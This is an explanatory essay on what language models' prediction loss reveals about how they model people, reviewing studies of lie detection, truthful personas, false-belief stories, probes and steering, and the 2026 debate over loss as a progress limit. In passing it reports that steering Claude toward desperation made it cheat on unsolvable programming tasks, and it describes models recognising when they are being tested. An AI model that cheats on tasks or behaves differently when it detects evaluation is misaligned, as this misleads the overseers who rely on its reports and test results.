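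Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than simple statistical methods at detecting lies, but this is weak evidence of what models in 2026 can do. The literature search ended in March 2025, and researchers had only prompted most of the large models, while they had trained the simpler methods on labelled lies. Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have a ceiling of 70% to 75%. We can't tell from their data whether that ceiling comes from the text itself or from the methods and labels that researchers have used.

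*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 material from psychological theories of lying. When the material came from a theory that people believe others by default, the models generally labelled more messages truthful, whether or not they were. Material about checking for verifiable details led them to label more messages deceptive in four of five datasets. Accuracy also depended on the kind of statement, and the two models did not differ significantly. Both models are now old, and there seems to be no comparable test of a 2026 model on human lies.

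### Truthful and untruthful authors

A model can also predict false statements by recognising unreliable sources, without catching any individual lie. TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether blood type affects personality. Joshi, Rando and colleagues explain in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that larger models at first did worse on the test, though later work found that truthfulness rose again at still larger sizes. A model trained on prediction may be predicting correctly when it gives a false answer, since many authors would have written it.

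Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to group authors into truthful and untruthful types, or personas. If a text repeats one conspiracy theory, for example, a model can assign a higher probability to another.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate how much this could reduce prediction loss. In their artificial text, each example contains two statements, which are either both correct or both random. A model that ignores the first statement has to spread its probability for the second between the correct answer and random ones. If there are many possible answers, the extra loss equals the entropy of whether the example is truthful. With 5% of examples untruthful, the extra loss is again 0.29 bits, but here it all falls on one token. Small transformers learned to separate true examples from false ones even when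 only 1% were false, where doing so could reduce the loss by at most 0.08 bits.

Real false statements may not cluster so neatly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same news article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an honest report that a meeting didn't take place would count as "false". The result is therefore weak evidence that untruthful statements cluster.

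Joshi and colleagues looked for personas in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful, based on the model's internal activity after the question but before the answer. The probe scored about 65 out of 100, better than guessing. They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. Human raters judged 58% of its answers to the remaining questions truthful, up from 32% before the training, even though these covered facts unrelated to the training questions.

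This could mean that training switched Alpaca to a truthful persona, but Alpaca might instead have learned that many of the test's questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of common misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is better evidence of a general change.

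Another experiment tested whether a model can represent the truth while predicting something false. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations from named sources. Some sources usually applied the correct rule for each operation, and others usually applied a wrong one. When the model was about to predict an answer from a mostly untruthful source, one probe recovered the correct answer 93% of the time and another recovered the false answer 96% of the time. Probes for an unrelated operation scored 48% and 25%. The networks seem to have computed both answers before outputting the one that matched the source. But the untruthful sources resembled people who sincerely believe a myth more than they resembled liars, because none of them knew the right answer and deliberately gave a wrong one.

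## What do trained models represent about people and situations?

Researchers have tested what models learn about people in two ways. One is to write stories in which the next word depends on what a character believes, and compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. The other is to look for the belief in the model's internal activity, and test whether changing that activity changes the model's answer. With both methods, they have found models that track beliefs, skills and events to some degree, but many of these models had been post-trained, so their abilities may not come from prediction alone.

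### People and GPT-3 on the same stories

In a false-belief test, a character misses something that the reader knows, and the reader has to predict what the character will do. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave people and GPT-3 the same false-belief stories. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back, and the story breaks off at either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right answer is "box". In the other version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the right answer is "basket".

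The researchers wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions, so that GPT-3 couldn't have memorized the answers. Every story names each location twice, and the versions vary which location comes first and which comes last. A model that always chose the most recently mentioned location would therefore score no better than chance.

People read one story each and typed a word. For GPT-3, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations:

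log-odds = log p("box") − log p("basket").

If GPT-3 gives "box" a probability of 0.3 and "basket" 0.1, the log-odds are positive and its answer counts as "box". The other 60% of its probability doesn't affect the result, so the test compares the probabilities of two words rather than measuring the model's loss.

People were right 82.7% of the time and GPT-3 74.5%. The human figure leaves out nearly half of the 1,156 participants, most of them because they couldn't say where the object was at the start and end of the story. People scored 55.8% with no exclusions, and 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3, when only the answers that named neither location were dropped. The exclusions seem fair, since three quarters of the failed check answers named neither location, which suggests that these people hadn't read the story. But GPT-3 did worse than people only when compared with attentive readers.

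Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for people's answers. They first predicted the answers from GPT-3's log-odds and from how each story was worded, then added whether the character had seen the object move. This improved the predictions considerably, which would not have happened if GPT-3 had captured everything people were responding to. People's answers therefore depended more on what the character had seen than GPT-3's probabilities did.

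The GPT-3 model in the main comparison had also learned to follow instructions. When the models had to produce the word themselves, an earlier base version was right on 60.4% of the stories and the later model on 73.4%. Post-training may explain some of this difference.

### Newer models and the word "thinks"

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models with public weights. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character had seen, and the average score was 56.4%. The best score was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's in the earlier test. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, including the base model, reached this score, so a model can match GPT-3's result without post-training. Seven additional models, most with around 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. None of the models fully accounted for people's answers.

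*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used the same stories and found a strange pattern that isn't visible in the scores. These are the results for three OLMo 2 models at the end of their prediction training. An informed character saw the object move, and a mistaken one didn't.

| Model | Mistaken, "goes to get" | Mistaken, "thinks" | Informed, "goes to get" | Informed, "thinks" |
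| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13B model usually chose the object's original location after "thinks", whether or not the character had seen it move. A program that always chose the original location after "thinks" and the new location after "goes to get" would be right half the time without reading the story.

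To separate this habit from sensitivity to the character's knowledge, we can calculate how much more often a model chose the original location when the character was mistaken than when the character was informed. Averaged over the two wordings, the difference was 15 percentage points for the 7B model, 28 for the 13B and 46 for the 32B. People's 82.7% accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. The larger models' answers therefore depended more on what the character had seen, even though they were often wrong about informed characters.

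The habit may even help models predict text. Someone who knows the book is in the basket would rarely write that Sean "thinks" it is there, because the word suggests that he might be wrong. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people's answers, and its size was near the middle of the models' range. A wrong answer after "thinks" can therefore reflect how writers use the word rather than a failure to follow the story.

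Kouwenhoven and colleagues then altered this tendency directly in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained model. They calculated the average difference between its activations for the "thinks" and "goes to get" wordings, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed other stories. Adding it to "goes to get" stories raised accuracy for mistaken characters and lowered it for informed ones, much as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it from "thinks" stories raised accuracy for informed characters. The model's answers therefore depended partly on a signal associated with the word "thinks", separately from the events in the story.

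### Stories that look like the test but aren't

Descriptions of false-belief tests are common in books and articles, so a model might learn their usual answer without learning why it is right. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) took two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered questions about correctly and changed them so that the usual answer was wrong. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the second, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

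| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the usual, now wrong, answer |
| --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
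| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply.

This is a strong argument against saying that GPT-3.5 had a general grasp of belief, though the stories are less clear tests of prediction. The cat stories still say John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which an author would normally mention only if John was about to make a mistake. The wording of the question also mattered. When the story about the transparent bag continued with Sam's delight at finding the bag and then "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%.

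*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on newly written stories with seven of these eight changes. Each model answered 14 questions and got half marks for partly correct explanations. On the ten questions that didn't involve the cat story's transparent or "on" versions, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned in writing first and 70% when it didn't. The other three models scored between 85% and 90%.

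All the models did badly on the remaining four questions, and only GPT-5 earned any marks. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although anyone entering the room would probably see the flower. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) had traced many earlier failures to a similar gap, in which models did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model can therefore fail these tests because it misjudges what people can see, even if it reasons well about beliefs.

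On another false-belief task, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the right container in every condition. GPT-4o often made mistakes, such as assuming the character would return to a position in the room rather than a particular container. Recent models have therefore improved a lot, but these were all post-trained, so their results are weak evidence of what prediction training alone taught them.

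### Why a probe is not enough

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so researchers also use probes to look for the character's belief in the model's activations. As with the small transformers trained on artificial sequences, finding the belief there doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe, rather than the model, may have learned to infer the belief from the words of the story.

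To see how much the probe did by itself, researchers compare it with one trained on a network with random internal numbers, which has learned nothing. To see whether the model uses the belief, they intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as the probe's reading implies. A common method is to add a direction d, often taken from the probe itself:

new activations = old activations + α × d,

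where α sets the strength of the change. Adding a random direction of similar strength shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

### Chess positions and the skill of players

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) is one of the clearest uses of both methods. Karvonen trained a transformer with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online chess games. The model was given no board or rules, but 99.8% of its moves were legal. It couldn't have done this by memorizing games, because all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

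The probes classified each of the 64 squares as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. They were right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when the network had random weights. Many squares are empty and some pieces rarely move, so a probe can do fairly well without any information from the network.

Karvonen then picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted it from the model's internal board, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. If the model used this board, it should now choose moves that would be legal without the piece. It did so 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the intervention. However, deleting one pawn also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

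The model had also learned about the players' skill. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Karvonen calculated the difference between the model's average activations in games by strong players and in games by weak players. He then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. The table shows the share of games the model won.

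| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the model predict the game as if the players were weak. This would be sensible, since people who open with terrible moves usually keep making them. Adding skill reversed part of the effect, so the model could have played better, but better moves were a worse prediction of what would come next.

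This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can teach a model about both a situation and an author. The skill result is slightly less certain, because the direction might represent good moves rather than a good player, and changing it would affect how well the model plays in either case. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the exact position limits every move and the players' skill affects most of them.

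### Beliefs in post-trained models

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a model represents what characters in stories believe. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only some versions of the story. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

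Probes could decode what was true in the story from many parts of the network. Noor's belief was harder to find, but probes on a group of components in the middle layers identified it with more than 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues describe the truth as the model's own belief, but a model could represent what is true in a story without believing anything.

They then tried to improve the model's answers to questions about characters' beliefs by adding different directions. The joint direction in the table is the one for cases where the character believes a false statement. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model was right about both the informed and the mistaken character.

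| Model and intervention | Informed | Mistaken | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat, joint direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction from the probe for the character's belief had no more effect than a random one, which is why a probe alone is weak evidence. The joint direction nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions, so something in it affects how the model handles beliefs. DeepSeek did better on mistaken characters but worse on informed ones, and the last column hardly changed. The intervention may just have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character is wrong.

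Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out more of the mechanism in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Most of their analysis used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and simple stories in which two people each fill a container, unaware of what the other is doing. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model seems to first identify the answer as the second drink in the story, then look back to retrieve "coffee".

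The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In another story, the right answer was tea, the first drink named. Copying the final token's activations from that story's late layers made the model answer "tea" to the question about Carla. Copying them from the middle layers instead made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in Bob and Carla's story but the wrong answer for both stories. This makes sense if the middle layers hold an instruction like "the first drink", which the model then applied to Bob and Carla's story.

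When a story says that one character can see what another does, the model uses a similar step to update the first character's knowledge with the second character's actions. These experiments show that the model uses its record of who did what. But the steps have little to do with minds, and the same procedure could be used to work out which drawer holds the spoons. It may be enough for tracking beliefs in a short story, where beliefs depend mostly on who saw which event. Prakash and colleagues also analyzed only questions that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism doesn't explain its mistakes.

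Neither experiment used a base model. The interventions on belief states described earlier included models trained only on prediction, but those models were trained on artificial sequences. There seems to be no equally direct test of whether a base model uses a character's belief to predict ordinary prose.

### Emotions and the identity of authors

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar experiment on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, another post-trained model. The researchers had Claude write stories about characters who felt particular emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, and strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. This shows that the patterns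 affect Claude's behaviour, but not that Claude feels anything.

The researchers think these patterns come largely from prediction training, because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different things. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) argues that a base model learns to predict many kinds of character and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, the assistant would use the same knowledge of people that the base model learned in order to predict authors.

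Models can also infer facts about real authors. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of Reddit users and asked for details such as where they lived, their sex and their income. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time. One comment mentions waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a way of turning right associated mainly with Melbourne. A model could use the same clue to predict Australian spelling or the name of a local football team.

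However, GPT-4 was a post-trained model answering a direct question, and the researchers didn't examine its activations. The result shows that GPT-4 could extract the information from the text when asked, but not that a model works out where an author lives whenever it predicts their next word.

### Events, places and dates

To represent that Sean is mistaken, a model must also represent that Anna moved the book while he was out. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested when models learn to track such events. They used versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved at different points in training. They added unfinished sentences about the facts of each story, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the", and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong completions.

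The base version of OLMo 2 13B generally learned where objects were, and who had moved them, before it did well on characters' beliefs, as we would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test within the first 1% of its training text, but took about 12.5% of the text to do better than chance on false beliefs. Pythia models, which were trained on far less text, never did better than chance on false beliefs, whatever their size.

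But OLMo 2 13B's answers about the events were inconsistent. When asked who had first put the object in its place, it tended to name the character who moved it later. It also gave more probability to the original location when the story ended with what the second character "thinks", although that character had just moved the object. This base model thus made the same mistake that Ullman found in GPT-3.5. It had apparently learned several partly separate skills, and could predict where a character would look without keeping track of who had put the object there.

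Text also has a setting in the real world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 models and recovered the approximate locations of places and the dates of news headlines. Placing a text in time can help prediction, as with the person queuing for a new iPhone, but much of this evidence comes from probes alone.

### Does a model know that it is a model?

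In AI research, situational awareness means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Me, Myself, and AI* with more than 13,000 questions. Some asked a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour, and others asked whether a prompt came from a test or a real user. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. Post-trained models did better than their base versions on these questions, but not on general knowledge.

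In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined whether models could tell tests from real use. The best models of that year usually could, though not as well as people. This is a kind of situational modelling, since it means working out why somebody wrote a prompt. A model could do it just by recognising what test questions look like, without knowing anything about itself.

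Predicting human text gives a model little direct reason to learn that it is a language model. Maria's story continues with "hid" because of what its author wanted, regardless of what kind of system is predicting the text. The predictor is also a language model for every document in training, so this fact can't help to distinguish one continuation from another, and ignoring it adds zero bits to the prediction loss. A base model can still learn what language models are from articles about them, as it does with other topics.

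This changes once the training text includes transcripts of AI systems. Whether an AI wrote a passage then varies from document to document, and it affects which words come next. Text from post-trained models is also unusually predictable. Suppose that the most likely next word has a 90% chance of being right in AI text, but a predictor that mistakes the text for human writing gives it only 70%. If we count only whether that word comes next, the mistake costs

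0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.17 bits per token.

If one token in 100 comes from an AI, failing to recognise AI authors adds an average of 0.0017 bits of loss per token over the whole text. This is about 30 times the loss from ignoring the cue in the paid reviews, so learning to recognise AI authors would be worthwhile quite early in training.

Recognising an AI author is different from self-knowledge. A base model trained on thousands of ChatGPT transcripts may continue a new one by calling itself ChatGPT, as those transcripts do, even if another company trained it. Predicting the transcript requires identifying the system that wrote it, which during training is usually not the model itself. Post-training can teach a model which system it is by rewarding correct statements about itself, which may be one reason the post-trained models did better on Laine and colleagues' test.

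## What can comparisons of loss not show?

Models predict ordinary text better than people do, but this does not show that they understand people better than other people do, even though what people write depends partly on what they believe, want and hide. Loss is an average over every token in a text, so a predictor can do badly on the few tokens where beliefs matter and make up for it on the rest.

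### Human-level loss is not a threshold

Suppose that one token in 100 depends on what somebody believes, wants or hides. On the other 99, a model's surprisal is half a bit lower than a person's on average. On the remaining one, the person gives the right word a probability of 80% and the model gives it 1%, so the model's surprisal there is 6.3 bits higher. The model still has the lower loss, by

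0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 6.3 ≈ 0.43 bits per token.

To lose its lead, the model would have to do 49.5 bits worse than the person on each of those tokens, giving the right word a probability about 800 trillion times lower.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern has appeared in real models. GPT-Neo-1.3B consistently beat people in the comparison game. The larger Pythia models probably predict text at least as well as GPT-Neo, yet they did no better than chance on stories about false beliefs. A model can therefore reach human-level loss without much social modelling.

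Social modelling doesn't require human-level loss either. People understand each other fairly well, even though small models predict web pages better than they do. Karvonen's chess model tracked how skilled the players were, but it would predict a newspaper article very poorly because it has seen only chess notation.

Models get much of their lead over people from names, facts and exact recall of earlier text. Human-level loss is therefore not a useful threshold, because people and models reach a given loss with different mixtures of abilities.

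Among models of the same family, those with lower loss tend to be better at social modelling. The larger OLMo 2 models, for example, were more sensitive to what a character had seen. This doesn't justify inferring that a model with lower loss than people is also better than them at social modelling. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older, but foot size doesn't predict reading ability among adults. Similarly, models in one family improve at many things together because they learn from similar text in similar ways, whereas people learned what they know about each other mostly from other experience.

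A predictor must use a given cue about an author to get its loss below a certain threshold. That threshold depends on the entropy of the text and on how often the cue matters, not on how well people predict.

### How an average hides rare tokens

*Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) describes next-word prediction on a large collection of text as "massively multi-task learning". Completing a sentence about what Dartmouth students do at weekends takes different knowledge from completing a sum or closing a bracket, but all three count towards the same loss. A model can improve at one of these tasks while getting worse at another, and the loss shows only the net result.

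In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked how the surprisal of individual tokens changes during training. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, each time with different random starting weights and the text in a different order, and saved 222 versions of the model from each run. They then calculated the surprisal of a million tokens, taken from text the models had not trained on, under every saved version.

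The loss over the whole collection fell smoothly during training, but surprisal for single tokens often dropped suddenly. Sometimes it rose and stayed high for a long time, which Chang and colleagues call forgetting. These jumps came at surprisingly similar stages in different runs, so most of them must have depended on the token, its context or what the model had already learned, rather than on chance.

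The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better in the end and were less likely to forget them. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. Their predictions then resembled those of a program that counts single words, and later those of programs that count sequences of two, three, four and five words. After that, they improved mainly on less likely continuations that depend on longer context. A word that depends on a character's secret would usually belong to this last group. However, the researchers did not sort tokens by whether they depended on beliefs or goals, and their models were tiny, so the results don't show when a large model learns such words.

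Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023), found a similar unevenness in models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. When models of different sizes had the same perplexity, they were improving most on a similar subset of tokens. Surprisal on the other tokens was hardly changing or had risen before it fell. Early in training, the models also raised the probability of grammatical sentences with made-up content. The small models stopped there, while the larger ones later learned to assign such sentences lower probability.

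That study also found that, on 74 multiple-choice tests, perplexity predicted how well a model learned from examples in its prompt, regardless of the model's size. So two models with the same loss usually have a lot in common, but they may still differ on rare tokens.

It is also hard to detect a change in rare tokens from the total. Suppose that a new version of a model does 3 bits worse than the old one on one kind of token, which makes up one token in 10,000. The overall loss rises by 0.0003 bits. If the two versions' surprisals on the same token typically differ by about 1 bit for unrelated reasons, we would need about

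(2 × 1 / 0.0003)² ≈ 44 million

tokens before the rise was twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Someone who knew which tokens to look at could see the same change in a few dozen passages.

### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Hong Liu and colleagues showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that two models can make identical predictions on one kind of text and still differ in what they can do elsewhere. They trained models on simplified text whose true probabilities they knew, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Two models that reach it must give the same probabilities on that text, because any difference from the true probabilities would raise the loss.

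The researchers then tested the models on other tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling also improved results, and changing the training algorithm affected them. Comparing losses could not show these differences, because the loss was already at its minimum.

Flatness did correlate with better results. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters hardly raise its loss. Liu and colleagues proved that the randomness in ordinary training pushes language models towards flatter solutions. Training therefore influences which of many equally good predictors we get.

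The result shows that prediction training alone can produce such differences. We can't use it to estimate how large they are in practice, because real language models never reach the entropy of real text and no two have exactly the same loss.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a more striking case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can make such predictions by working out the force on the planet, which is proportional to

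mass of planet × mass of sun / distance².

To see whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces themselves, which should have been easy if it already used them. It did badly, and the formula that best fit its answers was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for forces.

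The model did what it was trained to do. Planets follow ellipses, and one can extend an ellipse from its earlier points without knowing why the planet follows it. Kepler described the orbits decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, a model could learn how angry customers' letters usually continue without learning anything about anger that would help it predict how those customers behave in a shop.

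Vafa and colleagues also found that models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. But the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token, and Karvonen's model kept a detailed representation of the chessboard. Prediction training can produce either outcome, so one has to examine the particular model to find out which it produced.

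### The 2026 debate about loss as a measure of progress

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about what loss measures. On November 22, Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI has tracked its own loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

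OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion with the company's staff, it uses this code because they know it "is not out there", so a model can't have memorized it. Log-perplexity on the code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. The Rupture Brief reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76.

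Two days later, Cotra and Denain published an analysis of OpenAI's 13 data points for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026, and the second was 7.1 times as steep as the first. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

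One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up its prediction training for about two years. It could then apply two years of research, and much more computing power, within a few months. This would explain why its loss stayed nearly flat and then suddenly fell, even if the field was learning to train models no faster than before. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

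Techkoll reports that the faster fall in loss was not matched by a similar break in two broad measures of ability, METR's own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. In a research note of December 5, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens, as when they reason in writing. If so, capability scores could rise while loss hardly changed, and a fall in loss need not produce an equal jump in the scores. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results in Anthropic's reply.

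That reply came on December 4, when Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. A company can change its loss figure by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The table gives the examples from Kaplan's post, with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

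| Model | Log-perplexity on its maker's code | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability, so loss doesn't rank these models correctly. Mowshowitz argues that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must have come from post-training and reasoning. In these comparisons, the loss comes from a base model and the capability score from a product with further training, whereas Liu and colleagues studied models that themselves had equal loss.

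Ivanov measured how common this is among models whose weights are public. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the formula

ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date,

which accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This means that if two base models predict text equally well and the finished version of one comes out a year after the other's, we should expect the later one to score about 7 points higher. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in perplexity.

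If the same trend holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, since companies would move their effort to whatever the limit didn't cover. The result also gives some support for using loss as evidence of ability, because even among models with different makers and different post-training, a good part of the differences in ability correlated with differences in how well the base models predicted text.

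### What loss on code can show about social modelling

A company's private code contains some evidence about the people who wrote it. A function's name indicates what the programmer was trying to do, and a comment such as "temporary fix" suggests that the next lines will be crude. A model that predicts such code well must be good at some situational modelling. But code describes few people with false beliefs and contains hardly any lies, so a model's loss on code can't depend much on whether it understands false beliefs or lies.

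Loss on code could still be an indirect sign of how well a model predicts other text. Ivanov discusses an objection from Toby Ord, who pointed out that recent models train on more code, which might lower their loss on code without making them better at anything else. To check, Ivanov measured perplexity on three mixtures of text: code, web pages and miscellaneous material. The three figures correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed the main result. A model with a low loss on code therefore probably predicts web pages well too. It may still not predict people well, because loss on web pages is an average that can hide the tokens in question. The correlation also comes from models trained on broadly similar mixtures, and a model trained on code alone would surely not follow it.

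Differences in token vocabulary make such comparisons harder. If the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o covers the same code with 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.91 / 0.95 ≈ 0.96 per token, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then understate its improvement over GPT-4, unless OpenAI corrected for the change.

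Comparing losses across companies is even harder because each company tests on its own code. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the curves are comparable, and even the slopes may differ because one company's code has more left for a model to learn. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test collection is small. That makes the collection even less suitable for detecting changes in rare tokens.

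Post-training also complicates comparisons between people and models. Loss is informative mainly for base models, but most of the impressive results on stories about beliefs come from post-trained models. Relating a base model's loss to a post-trained model's score on a social test therefore involves two different systems, and post-training may have changed the ability being tested.

### What loss is good for

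Loss is still a useful measure of general progress. Kaplan calls it "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after prediction training. Loss is useful partly because it is continuous. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer to a hard question rises from 0.1% to 10%. If its first guess is still wrong, its exam score doesn't change, but its surprisal falls by 6.6 bits. Researchers can see the improvement long before the model gets the question right.

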